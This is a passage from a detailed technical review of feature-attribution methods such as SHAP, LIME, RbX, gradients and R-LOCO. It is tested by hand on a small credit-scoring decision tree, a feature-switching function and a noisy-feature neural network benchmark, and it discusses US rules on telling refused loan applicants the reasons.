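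The nearest-neighbour version is unclear too. Lemhadri and colleagues say that these models used only the locally relevant features. For the feature-switching data, that could mean a separate model for each side of the switch, in which case neither model would switch features. It could also mean a single model that uses every feature relevant on either side.

### How far the results can be trusted

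The formula for XOR contains another error. The paper gives the probability as $1/(1+x_1x_2)$, which equals 2 at $(1,-0.5)$ and −1 at $(1,-2)$. These are not valid probabilities, so the experiment must have used a different formula, most likely the version with $e^{x_1x_2}$ that Uçar and Hajiramezanali give. This misprint is probably harmless. The experiment appears to have no public code that would settle either question.

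Lemhadri and colleagues were also testing their own method, RbX, on problems that suit it. RbX was built for cases where changing several features together matters, and both XOR and orange skin contain such cases. The researchers left integrated gradients out of the comparison, although they criticize it for examining only a single line through the input space. They also tested SHAP with just one baseline, although they list sensitivity to the baseline as a reason to prefer RbX.

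RbX also requires choices that the simulations don't vary, including the closeness region and the context points. The simulations used 1,000 context points from the same distribution as the target points. A refused loan applicant would have to find or invent other realistic applications as context points, and RbX could miss part of the decision boundary if there were gaps among them.

The simulation also uses only ten features, all independent, which makes the test easier. With many more, SHAP would have sampling noise, and LIME would have more unused features to confuse with the weak ones. RbX would stay sparse, but it chooses the nearest edge point by distance across all features, including those the model ignores. Hundreds of unused features would largely determine which edge points RbX uses first, and this could worsen its ranking of the relevant features even if those features all still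 had finite distances.

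## A credit decision made by a small decision tree

On one real loan application, simple feature importance finds no relevant features, SHAP finds two or three, depending on the baseline, and LIME scores all six features in the published comparison. The model is a decision tree with eight leaves, small enough to check most of these scores by hand.

### The tree and the applicant

The data come from a challenge run by the credit-scoring company FICO and cover 2,502 applicants for home equity credit, with 23 features each. An outcome is "Bad" if the person fell more than 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account, and "Good" otherwise. Lemhadri and colleagues fitted a tree of depth 3 to 1,751 of these cases. It misclassified about 30% of the rest, compared with 26% for the best published model. The tree estimates the probability of a good outcome, and anything below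 0.5 counts as a refusal here.

The first split is on the external risk estimate, a summary score for which higher is better. The 1,370 training cases at or below 72.5 end up in four leaves:

| Risk estimate | Months since last credit inquiry | Age of oldest account (months) | Good outcomes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 72.5 | up to 0.5 | up to 253 | 131 of 686 | 0.191 |
| up to 72.5 | up to 0.5 | over 253 | 77 of 219 | 0.352 |
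| up to 63.5 | over 0.5 | any | 59 of 206 | 0.286 |
| 63.5 to 72.5 | over 0.5 | any | 144 of 259 | 0.556 |

Of the other 381 cases, which had risk estimates above 72.5, 65% had good outcomes. The tree splits them on the inquiry feature at 0.5 and then on two more features.

Lemhadri and colleagues picked an applicant at random. The applicant has a risk estimate of 61, zero months since the last inquiry and an oldest account that is 149 months old. These values lead to the first leaf, which gives a probability of 0.191.

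According to the paper's text, the tree uses six features, but the diagram shows five. The tree cannot use six, because a tree of depth 3 has at most seven splits, and five of the splits described above use only three features between them. The other two splits can add at most two more. At least one of the six features in the published comparison is therefore absent from the tree.

### Gradients and single changes

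None of the applicant's values lies on a threshold, so the exact gradient is zero for every feature. The finite-difference estimator could still give the inquiry feature a nonzero score. Lemhadri and colleagues don't report the estimator's scores for this applicant, but their other figures imply that the inquiry feature has a standard deviation of about 4.8 months. The applicant's value is half a month from the threshold, or about 0.104 standard deviations. The estimator steps 0.1 in each direction and adds a random shift of about 0.01, so if the features are standardized, roughly a third of its upward steps cross the threshold. Each crossing gives a slope of $(0.286-0.191)/0.2 \approx 0.48$, and the average over ten shifts would be around 0.17. If the feature were measured in months, a step of 0.1 would fall well short of the threshold and the score would be zero, so whether the estimator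 finds the inquiry feature would depend on the choice of units.

For simple feature importance, the closeness region contains every input that the tree would refuse. No single change gets the applicant out of it:

- Raising the months since the last inquiry above 0.5 leads to the leaf with probability 0.286.
- An oldest account of more than 253 months leads to 0.352.
- Raising the risk estimate to anything up to 72.5 has no effect, because the threshold at 63.5 applies only to people whose last inquiry was over half a month ago. Above 72.5 the applicant reaches the other half of the tree, in a leaf that must also be a refusal, since Lemhadri and colleagues found no single change that reverses the decision.
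- Changing any other feature leaves the applicant in the same leaf.

Every escape distance is therefore infinite. But raising both the risk estimate and the months since the last inquiry leads to the leaf with probability 0.556, which changes the decision.

RbX finds this pair. It measures escape distances from a flat-sided approximation of the closeness region. Using all the training cases as context points, it drew six boundaries and gave a distance of 2.5 for the risk estimate, 0.58 for the inquiry feature and infinity for every other feature. The 2.5 is exactly the gap between 61 and 63.5. The 0.58 is slightly more than the true gap of 0.5, probably because one of the boundaries was slightly tilted. Both features take whole-number values, so the applicant needs a risk estimate of 64 and one month without an inquiry.

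We can also describe this situation by counting features. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares an applicant with a reference person who gets the opposite decision. One measure is the smallest number of the applicant's values that must be replaced with the reference person's to reverse the decision. With a reference person in the 0.556 leaf, that number is two. A second measure starts from the reference person and counts how many of the applicant's values are enough to cause a refusal. Here the count is one, since either the low risk estimate or the recent inquiry is enough by itself, which is why fixing only one of them doesn't help. Sun and colleagues found that such counts usually average below three for models trained on real data, so this applicant's case is not unusual.

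### SHAP with two baselines

Lemhadri and colleagues computed SHAP scores with two different baselines, both from the 0.556 leaf. The published scores match a hand calculation if the oldest account is at most 253 months old in the first baseline (A) and older in the second (B). Only three features can then affect the output, so SHAP needs eight predictions:

| Features set to the applicant's values | Baseline A | Baseline B |
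|---|---|---|
| None | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Risk estimate | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Inquiry | 0.191 | 0.352 |
| Oldest account | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Risk estimate and inquiry | 0.191 | 0.352 |
| Risk estimate and oldest account | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Inquiry and oldest account | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| All three | 0.191 | 0.191 |

With baseline A, the oldest account never changes the output, so it scores zero and the calculation reduces to two features:

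$$\phi_{\text{risk}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.286-0.556)+(0.191-0.191)\bigr] \approx -0.13,$$

$$\phi_{\text{inquiry}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.191-0.556)+(0.191-0.286)\bigr] \approx -0.23.$$

(The first score is −0.1348 if the leaf values are not rounded.)

With baseline B, all three features matter. In the Shapley formula for three features, the weights are ⅓ for joining the empty set, ⅙ for joining each single feature and ⅓ for joining the other two. The inquiry feature gets

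$$\phi_{\text{inquiry}} = \tfrac13(0.352-0.556)+\tfrac16(0.352-0.286)+\tfrac16(0.191-0.556)+\tfrac13(0.191-0.286) \approx -0.15.$$

The oldest account changes the output only if the inquiry feature already has the applicant's value, which gives

$$\phi_{\text{oldest}} = \tfrac16(0.191-0.352)+\tfrac13(0.191-0.352) \approx -0.08.$$

The risk estimate again scores −0.13, but with baseline B, part of the inquiry feature's earlier score goes to the oldest-account feature. Each set of scores adds up to −0.365, the difference between the applicant's prediction and the baseline's.

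The two baseline people reach the same leaf and get the same prediction, and the tree doesn't use the age of the oldest account for either of them. That age affects the scores only because SHAP combines the baseline's old account with the applicant's recent inquiry.

Other reasonable baselines change the explanation more. More than half of the training cases had an inquiry value of at most 0.5, and 78% had a risk estimate of at most 72.5. The tree therefore refuses a baseline made of the median of every feature, and it also refuses every combination of that baseline's values with the applicant's. The risk estimate and the inquiry feature then both score zero, although only they could reverse the decision. If the baseline comes from the 0.352 leaf, the whole difference of −0.161 is attributed to the oldest-account feature.

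The match with the hand calculation also shows that the SHAP package's sampling of subsets caused no visible error in these scores. But the published comparison omits the other 17 features, so it doesn't show whether SHAP gave any of them a small nonzero score.

### LIME over 1,000 runs

The LIME scores come from the package's default settings, except that Lemhadri and colleagues turned discretization off, which they say greatly improved its performance. They ran LIME 1,000 times and published one run chosen at random:

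| Feature | Applicant's value | RbX distance | LIME | SHAP, baseline A | SHAP, baseline B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate | 61 | 2.5 | 0.12 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Months since last inquiry | 0 | 0.58 | 0.084 | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| Age of oldest account | 149 | ∞ | 0.018 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Average age of accounts | 49 | ∞ | 0.016 | 0 | 0 |
| Months since last delinquency | 3 | ∞ | 0.0067 | 0 | 0 |
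| Accounts ever 60 days late | 1 | ∞ | 0.0011 | 0 | 0 |

LIME's and SHAP's values are compatible despite their opposite signs. LIME's 0.12 means a higher risk estimate raises the predicted probability, and SHAP's −0.13 means the applicant's low risk estimate reduced it.

LIME ranks the risk estimate first, while RbX ranks the inquiry feature first once both distances are in standard deviations (0.12 against 0.32), as does SHAP with both baselines. LIME's order reflects the whole dataset more than this applicant. With 23 features, its default weights move the centre of the samples only about 7% of the way from the training average to the applicant, so another applicant would get almost the same list. This is also why LIME gives the average age of accounts nearly the same score as the age of the oldest account, even though the tree can use the average age only for people with risk estimates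 above 72.5.

In 46 of the 1,000 runs, LIME gave a feature that isn't in the tree a higher score than one of the six said to be in it, though the tree uses only five. This is an error rate for the ranking, although Lemhadri and colleagues present it as a failure of sparsity. LIME keeps ten features by default, so practically every run fails on sparsity by including features the tree doesn't use.

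The ranking is very good. If each of the 46 runs misplaced one feature out of six, the average recovery rate would be about 99%. The errors probably involve the features with the smallest scores, since the risk estimate and the inquiry feature have much larger scores than the rest.

The disagreement between five and six features affects this count too. If one of the six isn't in the tree, its LIME score would be sampling noise, like the scores of the 17 features left out of the comparison. If all 18 behaved alike, at least one of the 17 would outrank it in about 94% of runs, far from the reported 4.6%. Either the count used only the five features in the diagram, or it came from a different tree.

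### Whether the age of the oldest account is relevant

The methods disagree most clearly about the oldest account. RbX leaves it out, LIME includes it, and SHAP's answer depends on the baseline.

The case for including the account's age is that it affects the prediction. If the account were more than 253 months old and nothing else changed, the probability would rise from 0.191 to 0.352, a larger increase than changing the inquiry feature alone would produce. A lender that sets interest rates by the predicted probability would offer different terms at 0.352, so anyone who wants to understand the 0.191 should know about the account's age.

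The argument for leaving out the age of the oldest account is that it has no effect on the decision. The tree refuses people in both leaves below the split on account age, and it doesn't use the feature anywhere else. So changing the account's age can't change the decision for any applicant, whatever their other features are. An applicant who waited the nearly nine years needed to pass the threshold, with everything else the same, would still be refused.

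Both arguments are correct because they concern different functions. The probability depends on the oldest account, so detection power requires a nonzero score, but the yes-or-no decision doesn't depend on it, so sparsity requires a score of zero. Someone who wants an explanation of the refusal needs the score for the yes-or-no decision.

SHAP's attributions no longer depend on the choice between baselines A and B if it explains the decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Both baselines then give the risk estimate and the inquiry feature −½ each and the oldest account zero. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people a similar tree, in which a patient's risk of disease was high only with both a fever and a cough, and asked them to divide the increase in risk between the two symptoms. The most popular answer was also an equal split.

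The closeness region determines which function RbX and simple feature importance explain. Suppose the region contained all predictions between 0.1 and 0.3 instead of all refusals. The oldest account would then have a simple escape distance of 104 months, because that change gives a prediction of 0.352, which is outside the region. The inquiry feature would still have an infinite distance, because changing it alone raises the prediction only to 0.286. If the upper limit were 0.25, both distances would be finite.

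### Boosted trees

Lemhadri and colleagues also explained a gradient-boosted ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many trees. The ensemble isn't sparse and is too complicated to draw, so there is no list of relevant features to score the explanations against. All the simple escape distances were again infinite, and they conclude that simple feature importance provides no information here.

That is true if the aim is to rank features, but the result does tell the applicant that changing any one feature won't be enough to reverse the refusal, provided that the search covered each feature's full range. Anyone with query access can also partly test an explanation of such a model without a known list of relevant features. If the explanation implies that two particular changes would reverse the refusal, they can submit an application with both changes and see whether it is approved. This test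 can confirm that the two features matter together, but it can't show that the explanation is complete.

### What US lenders have to tell a refused applicant

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them they can request those reasons. Under the regulation's text (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*), these must be the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

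The CFPB's official *Comment for 1002.9* contains close parallels to sparsity and detection power. When a lender uses a credit scoring system, the reasons it gives may relate only to factors the system actually scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The comment sets no fixed number of reasons, but it states that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender that reported LIME's top four features for this applicant would include the average age of accounts, which the tree doesn't use for anyone with a risk estimate of 61.

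The comments accept two ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among all applicants, or with the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score. On a scorecard that simply adds up points, these differences are the SHAP scores for the corresponding background data, so the regulation allows more than one baseline. A tree has no separate points for each factor, so neither comparison applies to it directly. The comments also allow any other method that gives substantially similar results, but they don't explain how to judge similarity for a tree.

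These requirements remained in place in 2026, although the CFPB had withdrawn some of its guidance on them. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with the notices that lenders must send when they base decisions on complex algorithms. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew it on May 12, 2025, along with a circular on sample forms. The bureau then amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, none of which removes the duty to give reasons. They concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs.

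The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Colorado will also require a different kind of disclosure from January 1, 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks there will have to tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them, show them all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct errors. A complete list of data would help this applicant find a wrong entry, but it wouldn't identify the risk estimate and the recent inquiry as the two features that led to the refusal.

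## A model that uses different features in different regions

SHAP can rank a feature that has no effect near the target point above one that does, even when the SHAP values are computed exactly and the features are independent. Amoukou and Brunel show this with a function that outputs $x_1+x_2$ when $x_6$ is zero or negative and $x_3+x_4$ when $x_6$ is positive. The function is linear on each side of the jump, so where $x_6$ is negative, the gradient is nonzero only for $x_1$ and $x_2$.

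### The Shapley values

The six features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so each averages zero and $x_6$ is positive half the time. The target point has negative $x_6$, and the background data come from the same distribution as the features.

Shapley values of a sum are sums of Shapley values, so each term of the function can be treated separately. The term $x_1$ counts only when $x_6\le0$, so two features affect it:

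$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=\tfrac12x_1,\quad v(\{6\})=0,\quad v(\{1,6\})=x_1.$$

The second value is $\tfrac12x_1$ because half the background rows have a positive $x_6$, which turns the term off. The third is zero because an unknown $x_1$ averages zero. Therefore

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(\tfrac12x_1-0)+(x_1-0)\bigr]=\tfrac34x_1.$$

The term $x_3$ counts only when $x_6>0$. Knowing $x_3$ alone gives $\tfrac12x_3$, and knowing both features gives 0, because the target's own $x_6$ turns the term off:

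$$\phi_3=\tfrac12\bigl[(\tfrac12x_3-0)+(0-0)\bigr]=\tfrac14x_3.$$

If $x_1=0.2$ and $x_3=0.8$, their scores are 0.15 and 0.20, so the inactive feature, $x_3$, ranks higher. This happens whenever $|x_3|$ is more than three times $|x_1|$, which is true for one target point in six.

The inactive feature gets credit because half of all orders add $x_3$ before $x_6$. In those orders, $x_6$ still comes from the background when $x_3$ is added, and the model uses $x_3$ whenever $x_6$ is positive. If $x_6$ were positive in a share $p$ of the background, the factors would be $1-p/2$ for the active features and $p/2$ for the inactive ones.

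The switch itself scores $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)$, and the unused $x_5$ scores zero. At one target point with an output of 0.8, the four methods give:

| Feature | Value | Gradient | Escape distance | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (active) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| $x_2$ (active) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| $x_3$ (inactive) | 0.8 | 0 | ∞ | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| $x_4$ (inactive) | −0.6 | 0 | ∞ | −0.15 | −0.48 |
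| $x_5$ (unused) | 0.9 | 0 | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_6$ (switch) | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

These figures are calculated. For the escape distances, a prediction counts as close if it is within 0.5 of the original. The LIME column assumes the package's default settings and unlimited samples.

### What the theorem proves

Amoukou and Brunel generalize the example to any function that divides the input space into boxes and follows a linear formula in each. They assume independent features. For a feature $l$ that doesn't define the border of any box, their result simplifies to

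$$\phi_l=\bigl(x_l-\mathbb{E}[X_l]\bigr)\sum_k c_k\,a_{l,k}.$$

Here $a_{l,k}$ is the feature's slope in box $k$. The weight $c_k$ is the chance that a mixture of the target point and a background row falls in box $k$, averaged over all orders of adding features. The score is therefore the feature's weighted average slope multiplied by its distance from its mean. In the switching function, the weights are ¾ for the target's region and ¼ for the other. A feature with no slope in the target's box can still get a nonzero score from its slopes in other boxes, so SHAP fails local sparsity.

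The paper defines the globally important features as those that set the borders of the regions. By that definition, $x_3$ is globally irrelevant, although it helps determine the output for half of all inputs. The theorem's claim that SHAP can give importance to a feature that is both "locally irrelevant" and "globally irrelevant" is therefore weaker than it sounds.

A feature that is irrelevant in the ordinary sense has a slope of zero in every box, and no box's border depends on it. The formula therefore gives it a value of zero, as ordinary sparsity requires.

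Amoukou and Brunel's proof also covers only box-shaped regions, but they apply its conclusion to ReLU networks, whose linear regions usually have slanted borders. The conclusion is still plausible for these networks, because the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does cover them. Decision trees do have box-shaped regions, but all their slopes are zero. Amoukou and Brunel's theorem defines a locally active feature as one with a nonzero slope, so no feature qualifies in a tree like the credit model, and the theorem can't be used to determine which features matter there.

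SHAP can also miss the active feature completely. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use two features that are uniform between −½ and 3/2. The output is $x_1$ if $x_1\ge\tfrac12$. Otherwise it is $x_2+1$ if $x_2\ge\tfrac12$, and $x_2-2$ if not. At the target point $(1,1)$,

$$v(\varnothing)=\tfrac12,\quad v(\{1\})=1,\quad v(\{2\})=\tfrac32,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1.$$

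The two contributions of $x_1$, ½ and −½, cancel, so $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores ½. But near the target point the output is $x_1$, so this explanation fails both local sparsity and detection power.

Létoffé and colleagues also give a continuous function with the same scores, to show that the jump isn't the cause. That example is less clear-cut, because $x_2$ does matter near the target point in combination with $x_1$. Changing $x_2$ has no effect while $x_1$ stays at 1, but if $x_1$ falls to 0.9, raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.83.

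### R-LOCO

Amoukou and Brunel propose their own method, R-LOCO (regional leave-out-covariates). It scores a feature by how much prediction error rises without it, averaged over a group of similar cases:

1. Fit one model of the outcome on all the features, and one more for each feature left out.
2. For every data point, record how much the error grows when each feature is missing. This gives a list of $d$ numbers per point.
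3. Cluster the points by these lists, so that points in a cluster depend on the same features.
4. Give each point the average list of its cluster. A new point joins the cluster closest to it in the input space.

The method needs only a fixed table of inputs and predictions, with no new queries to the model. In the switching function, leaving out $x_1$ adds an error of $x_1^2$ when $x_6$ is negative and no error when $x_6$ is positive. If the models are exact and the clusters are perfect, the method gives $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_6$ a score of ⅓ each at a point where $x_6$ is negative, and gives the other features zero.

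R-LOCO gives every point in the region these same scores, so it explains the region more than the individual prediction. An applicant whose $x_1$ is almost exactly average gets the same score for $x_1$ as an applicant with an extreme value.

The paper also proves that if a cluster lies inside one region, its scores don't depend on the formulas in other regions. The proof covers only features that don't define the borders between regions. It can't extend to $x_6$, which switches between the two formulas, because leaving it out mixes them.

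### The experiments

The experiments use three functions and average the results over 50 runs:

- *First order:* the switching function.
- *Second order:* $x_1+x_2^2+\sqrt{|x_3|}$ when $x_{10}\le0$, and the same formula applied to $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_6$ otherwise.
- *Interactions:* two switches. The sign of $x_3$ selects either $3\sqrt3\,x_1x_2$ or $\sqrt3\,x_4x_5$, the sign of $x_8$ selects either $3x_6x_7$ or $x_9x_{10}$, and the output is the sum of the two selected terms.

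Amoukou and Brunel treat the $k$ features in the active formula as the correct answer and count how many appear among a method's top $k$. This is the recovery rate, which they call the true-positive rate. They leave the switches out of the scoring because they could also be considered important. They ran SHAP with the package's exact algorithm and LIME with its default settings.

| Method | First order | Second order | Interactions |
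|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| LOCO on the whole dataset | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO given the true regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| *Random choice (calculated)* | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| *Exact gradient (calculated)* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With two switches, R-LOCO has to find four regions by clustering. Most of its mistakes disappear when it is given the true regions, so most of them come from the clustering step. Someone explaining a real model wouldn't have the true regions and would have to rely on that step.

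Clustering by error also works better than clustering by the inputs, which gave 0.89, 0.74 and 0.65. On the switching function, the inputs $x_1$ to $x_5$ only add noise when searching for the border, while the errors for $x_1$ to $x_4$ differ sharply between the two sides of the border.

SHAP's reported rates are too low to come from exact Shapley values. On the switching function, the factors of ¾ and ¼ imply a recovery rate of 43/54, or about 0.80, almost twice the reported 0.41. Leaving the switch, $x_6$, in the ranking by mistake wouldn't explain the gap, because the rate would still be 0.47 even if $x_6$ took one of the two places every time.

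The other two functions have the same problem. Each active term has an inactive counterpart of the same form, and exact Shapley values always give the active one more weight, even after allowing for the different coefficients. Using exact Shapley values should therefore recover more than half of the active features on every function, but the reported rates are all below half and close to what random choice would give. The paper doesn't explain this. Its text also gives a range of 30% to 66% for SHAP and LIME, although no rate for either in its table exceeds 53%.

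The failure of local sparsity follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on these numbers. But the experiments probably overstate how often this failure makes SHAP's ranking wrong.

Amoukou and Brunel also tested R-LOCO on two real datasets, diabetes and California housing, by setting the top-ranked features to zero and measuring the increase in prediction error. R-LOCO beat SHAP and LIME, but the relevant features in these datasets are not known, and the test favors R-LOCO because it scores methods on the quantity that R-LOCO estimates.

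### LIME and its bandwidth

LIME's result on the switching function is more believable. For a target point with negative $x_6$, with six features and default settings, samples with negative $x_6$ carry only 52% of the weight. The other 48% comes from samples where the model uses $x_3$ and $x_4$. LIME therefore treats active and inactive features almost alike, and the quartile bins largely determine which rank first. With 5,000 samples, the calculated recovery rate is about 0.6, close to the reported 0.53.

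Halving the default kernel width raises the correct region's share only from 52% to 58%. A much narrower kernel would leave almost no weight for the regression to use.

In an appendix to the paper, Amoukou and Brunel tested the effect of the bandwidth (kernel width) on a real dataset of 1,000 German credit cases with 20 features. They trained a random forest and ran LIME with two widths, the median distance between data points and half of it. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign. Since the width doesn't affect LIME's default scores for a linear model, the changes must come from the forest's nonlinearity or from sampling noise. The appendix doesn't report how many signs change between two runs with the same width, which would show how much is due to noise.

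The same appendix reports nonzero LIME scores for $x_1$ and $x_3$ on a version of the switching function, but it prints the function with zero coefficients for both features. If those coefficients were correct, the function would never use either feature, and the example would show a failure of ordinary sparsity. The surrounding text describes $x_1$ as active, so the printed coefficients are probably a mistake.

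### Gradients and escape distances

The paper didn't test gradients, which would have had a perfect score. Wherever $x_6$ is negative, the gradient of the switching function is $(1,1,0,0,0,0)$. On the other two functions, the derivatives of the active features are nonzero at almost every input, and those of the inactive features are zero. The gradient would therefore beat R-LOCO on all three functions, and on the third it would also beat the version of R-LOCO that is given the true regions.

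Nonsmooth models don't all defeat gradients, then. Unlike a decision tree, the switching function has informative slopes between its jumps.

The gradient does miss the switch, $x_6$. Moving $x_6$ from −0.3 to just above zero would change the output in the table from 0.8 to 0.2, but the derivative with respect to $x_6$ is zero. The scoring rule doesn't count this miss because it leaves the switch out of the relevant features. If $x_6$ counted as a third relevant feature, the exact gradient would recover two out of three. The finite-difference estimator of Lemhadri and colleagues finds the switch only when $x_6$ is within about 0.1 of zero, which is true of one target point in ten.

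Simple feature importance does better on the example in the table. It finds $x_1$, $x_2$ and the switch, $x_6$, which it ranks first because $x_6$ is only 0.3 from the border. It gives $x_3$ and $x_4$ infinite distances because changing either one alone has no effect while $x_6$ is negative. But it would miss the switch if the two formulas gave outputs within 0.5 of each other, as they do at many target points.

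### The case for and against local sparsity

The bank in the earlier example uses business turnover only for self-employed applicants. If a salaried applicant sees turnover among the reasons for her refusal, she may try to raise it, which can't help her. This is the practical argument for local sparsity, and it applies to anyone who uses an explanation to work out what would change a prediction.

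A defender of SHAP can reply that it answers a different question. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) prove that a SHAP score is an average over comparisons with single background rows, and they interpret it as answering the contrastive question of why this input got this prediction compared with those rows. The feature $x_3$ scores exactly zero against a row with negative $x_6$, and $\tfrac12(x_3-r_3)$ against a row with positive $x_6$ and an $x_3$ value of $r_3$. So the whole score of $x_3$ comes from comparisons with inputs to which the other formula applies. Similarly, asking why a salaried applicant's result differs from that of applicants in general involves a comparison with self-employed applicants.

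This reply explains where the score comes from but doesn't fully justify it. When the target point is compared with a row $r$ with positive $x_6$, the two predictions are $x_1+x_2$ and $r_3+r_4$, and the target's own $x_3$ affects neither. It affects the score only through inputs that mix values from the two points, such as a salaried applicant whom the model treats as self-employed. Anyone defending the score has to argue that these hypothetical people belong in the explanation.

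Merrick and Taly want users to choose the comparison group deliberately. In a model of loan defaults, they explained a rejected application first against all applications and then against accepted ones only. The attributions for credit score and income each rose from 0.00 to 0.02. On the switching function, a background of rows with negative $x_6$ would give $x_3$ and $x_4$ attributions of zero and restore local sparsity. It would also give $x_6$ zero, so SHAP, like the gradient, would fail to show that the prediction depends on $x_6$. *Regional* methods also restrict the comparison. *GRANITE* (2026), for instance, looks for regions in which different explanation methods agree.

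Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give a reason to keep the two questions separate. They define local attribution as measuring how the output responds to a feature, and global attribution as dividing the output's value among the features. They prove that no list with one score per feature can do both for every piecewise linear model. A list of $d$ scores is too short because a linear formula in $d$ features has $d + 1$ numbers, the $d$ slopes and an intercept.

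The paper's example is a function that equals $x_1+3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1+x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline at the origin, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 10 and 6 at the point $(4,4)$, but 2.5 and 3.5 at $(1.5,1.5)$. The ranking of the features reverses, although the same formula applies at both points, because most of the path from the baseline to $(1.5,1.5)$ lies in the region where the other formula applies.

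SHAP's insensitivity to distance is harder to defend. It gives $x_3$ the same score whether $x_6$ is −0.01 or −0.99. At −0.01, a tiny change would make the model use $x_3$, so a user could reasonably count it as relevant, but at −0.99, $x_6$ would have to move across half its range. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found the same problem with a function that equals $2x_2^2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. SHAP and LIME gave $x_1$, whose sign determines which formula applies, a constant score on each side of the border, regardless of distance. Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to nearby background rows, gave $x_1$ a lower score as the distance grew.

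Local sparsity also has the drawback that it can give the switch a score of zero, when the switch may be what an applicant most needs to know about. A definition of relevance from logic avoids this. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. For the target point in the table, that set is $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_6$. They propose computing Shapley values for a game in which a set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. The three features then score ⅓ each and the others score zero.

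These scores ignore distance too, since the guarantee has to hold over the whole input space. Exact scores take a lot of computation, so for complex models the researchers check the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. If no input in the sample violates the guarantee, a feature the prediction depends on can still score zero.

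## Neural networks trained on data with noise features

*AGOP-IxG* compares five methods on neural networks trained on 20 features, most of them pure noise. LIME found more of the relevant features than SHAP or the gradient methods when the network had learned a linear rule, but fewer than any of them when the rule was nonlinear. The benchmark scores methods against the rule that generated the data, so a method loses points if it correctly reports that a network responds to noise.

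### The AGOP-IxG benchmark

Each dataset has 5,000 rows and three classes. Each class has a score that depends on a few features, and the label is the class with the highest score after the addition of random noise. Numbering the features from 1, the scores are:

| Dataset | Class A | Class B | Class C | Noise features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | weighted sum of $x_1$–$x_5$ | same features, other weights | same features, other weights | 15 |
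| Sparse nonlinear | $\sin(x_1)+x_2^2$ | $x_3x_4+x_5$ | $\cos(x_1+x_2)+x_4^2$ | 15 |
| Interaction | $x_1x_2+x_3$ | $x_4x_5+x_6$ | $x_1x_4+x_2x_5$ | 14 |

A network with four hidden layers trains on 4,000 rows, and the methods explain its correct predictions on the other 1,000. The results are averages over four random seeds, each with a new dataset and a new network. Test accuracy was 92% on the linear data, 85% on the sparse data and 84% on the interaction data.

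The benchmark calculates a feature's true attribution by multiplying the slope of the winning class's score with respect to that feature by the feature's distance from its mean. It then takes absolute values and scales them to add up to 1. Noise features get zero. For the nonlinear datasets, the benchmark estimates the slopes by finite differences on the dataset's formula, and the calculation does not query the network for any dataset.

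The table shows the recovery rate, called top-k precision in the paper, and the share of the total score assigned to noise features. The times are for the whole test set.

| Method | Linear: recovery | Linear: noise share | Sparse: recovery | Sparse: noise share | Interaction: recovery | Interaction: noise share | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.895 | 0.066 | 0.514 | 0.244 | 0.521 | 0.402 | 0.02–0.10 |
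| LIME | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.423 | 0.619 | 0.367 | 0.629 | 15 |
| SHAP | 0.801 | 0.160 | 0.515 | 0.409 | 0.478 | 0.496 | 33 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.685 | 0.245 | 0.441 | 0.453 | 0.463 | 0.526 | 2 |
| Input times gradient | 0.643 | 0.299 | 0.440 | 0.461 | 0.467 | 0.536 | 0.01 |
| *Random order, equal scores (calculated)* | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 | |

SHAP here refers to DeepExplainer, an algorithm that approximates SHAP scores from the network's internals. It used 200 background rows. LIME used 1,000 samples, a fifth of its package's default, which makes its sampling noise about 2.2 times larger than at the default setting.

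The paper also proposes AGOP-IxG, the method that does best on most of these measures. It starts from input times gradient, but first multiplies the gradient by a matrix averaged over the training data,

$$M = \frac1n\sum_i g_i g_i^\top,$$

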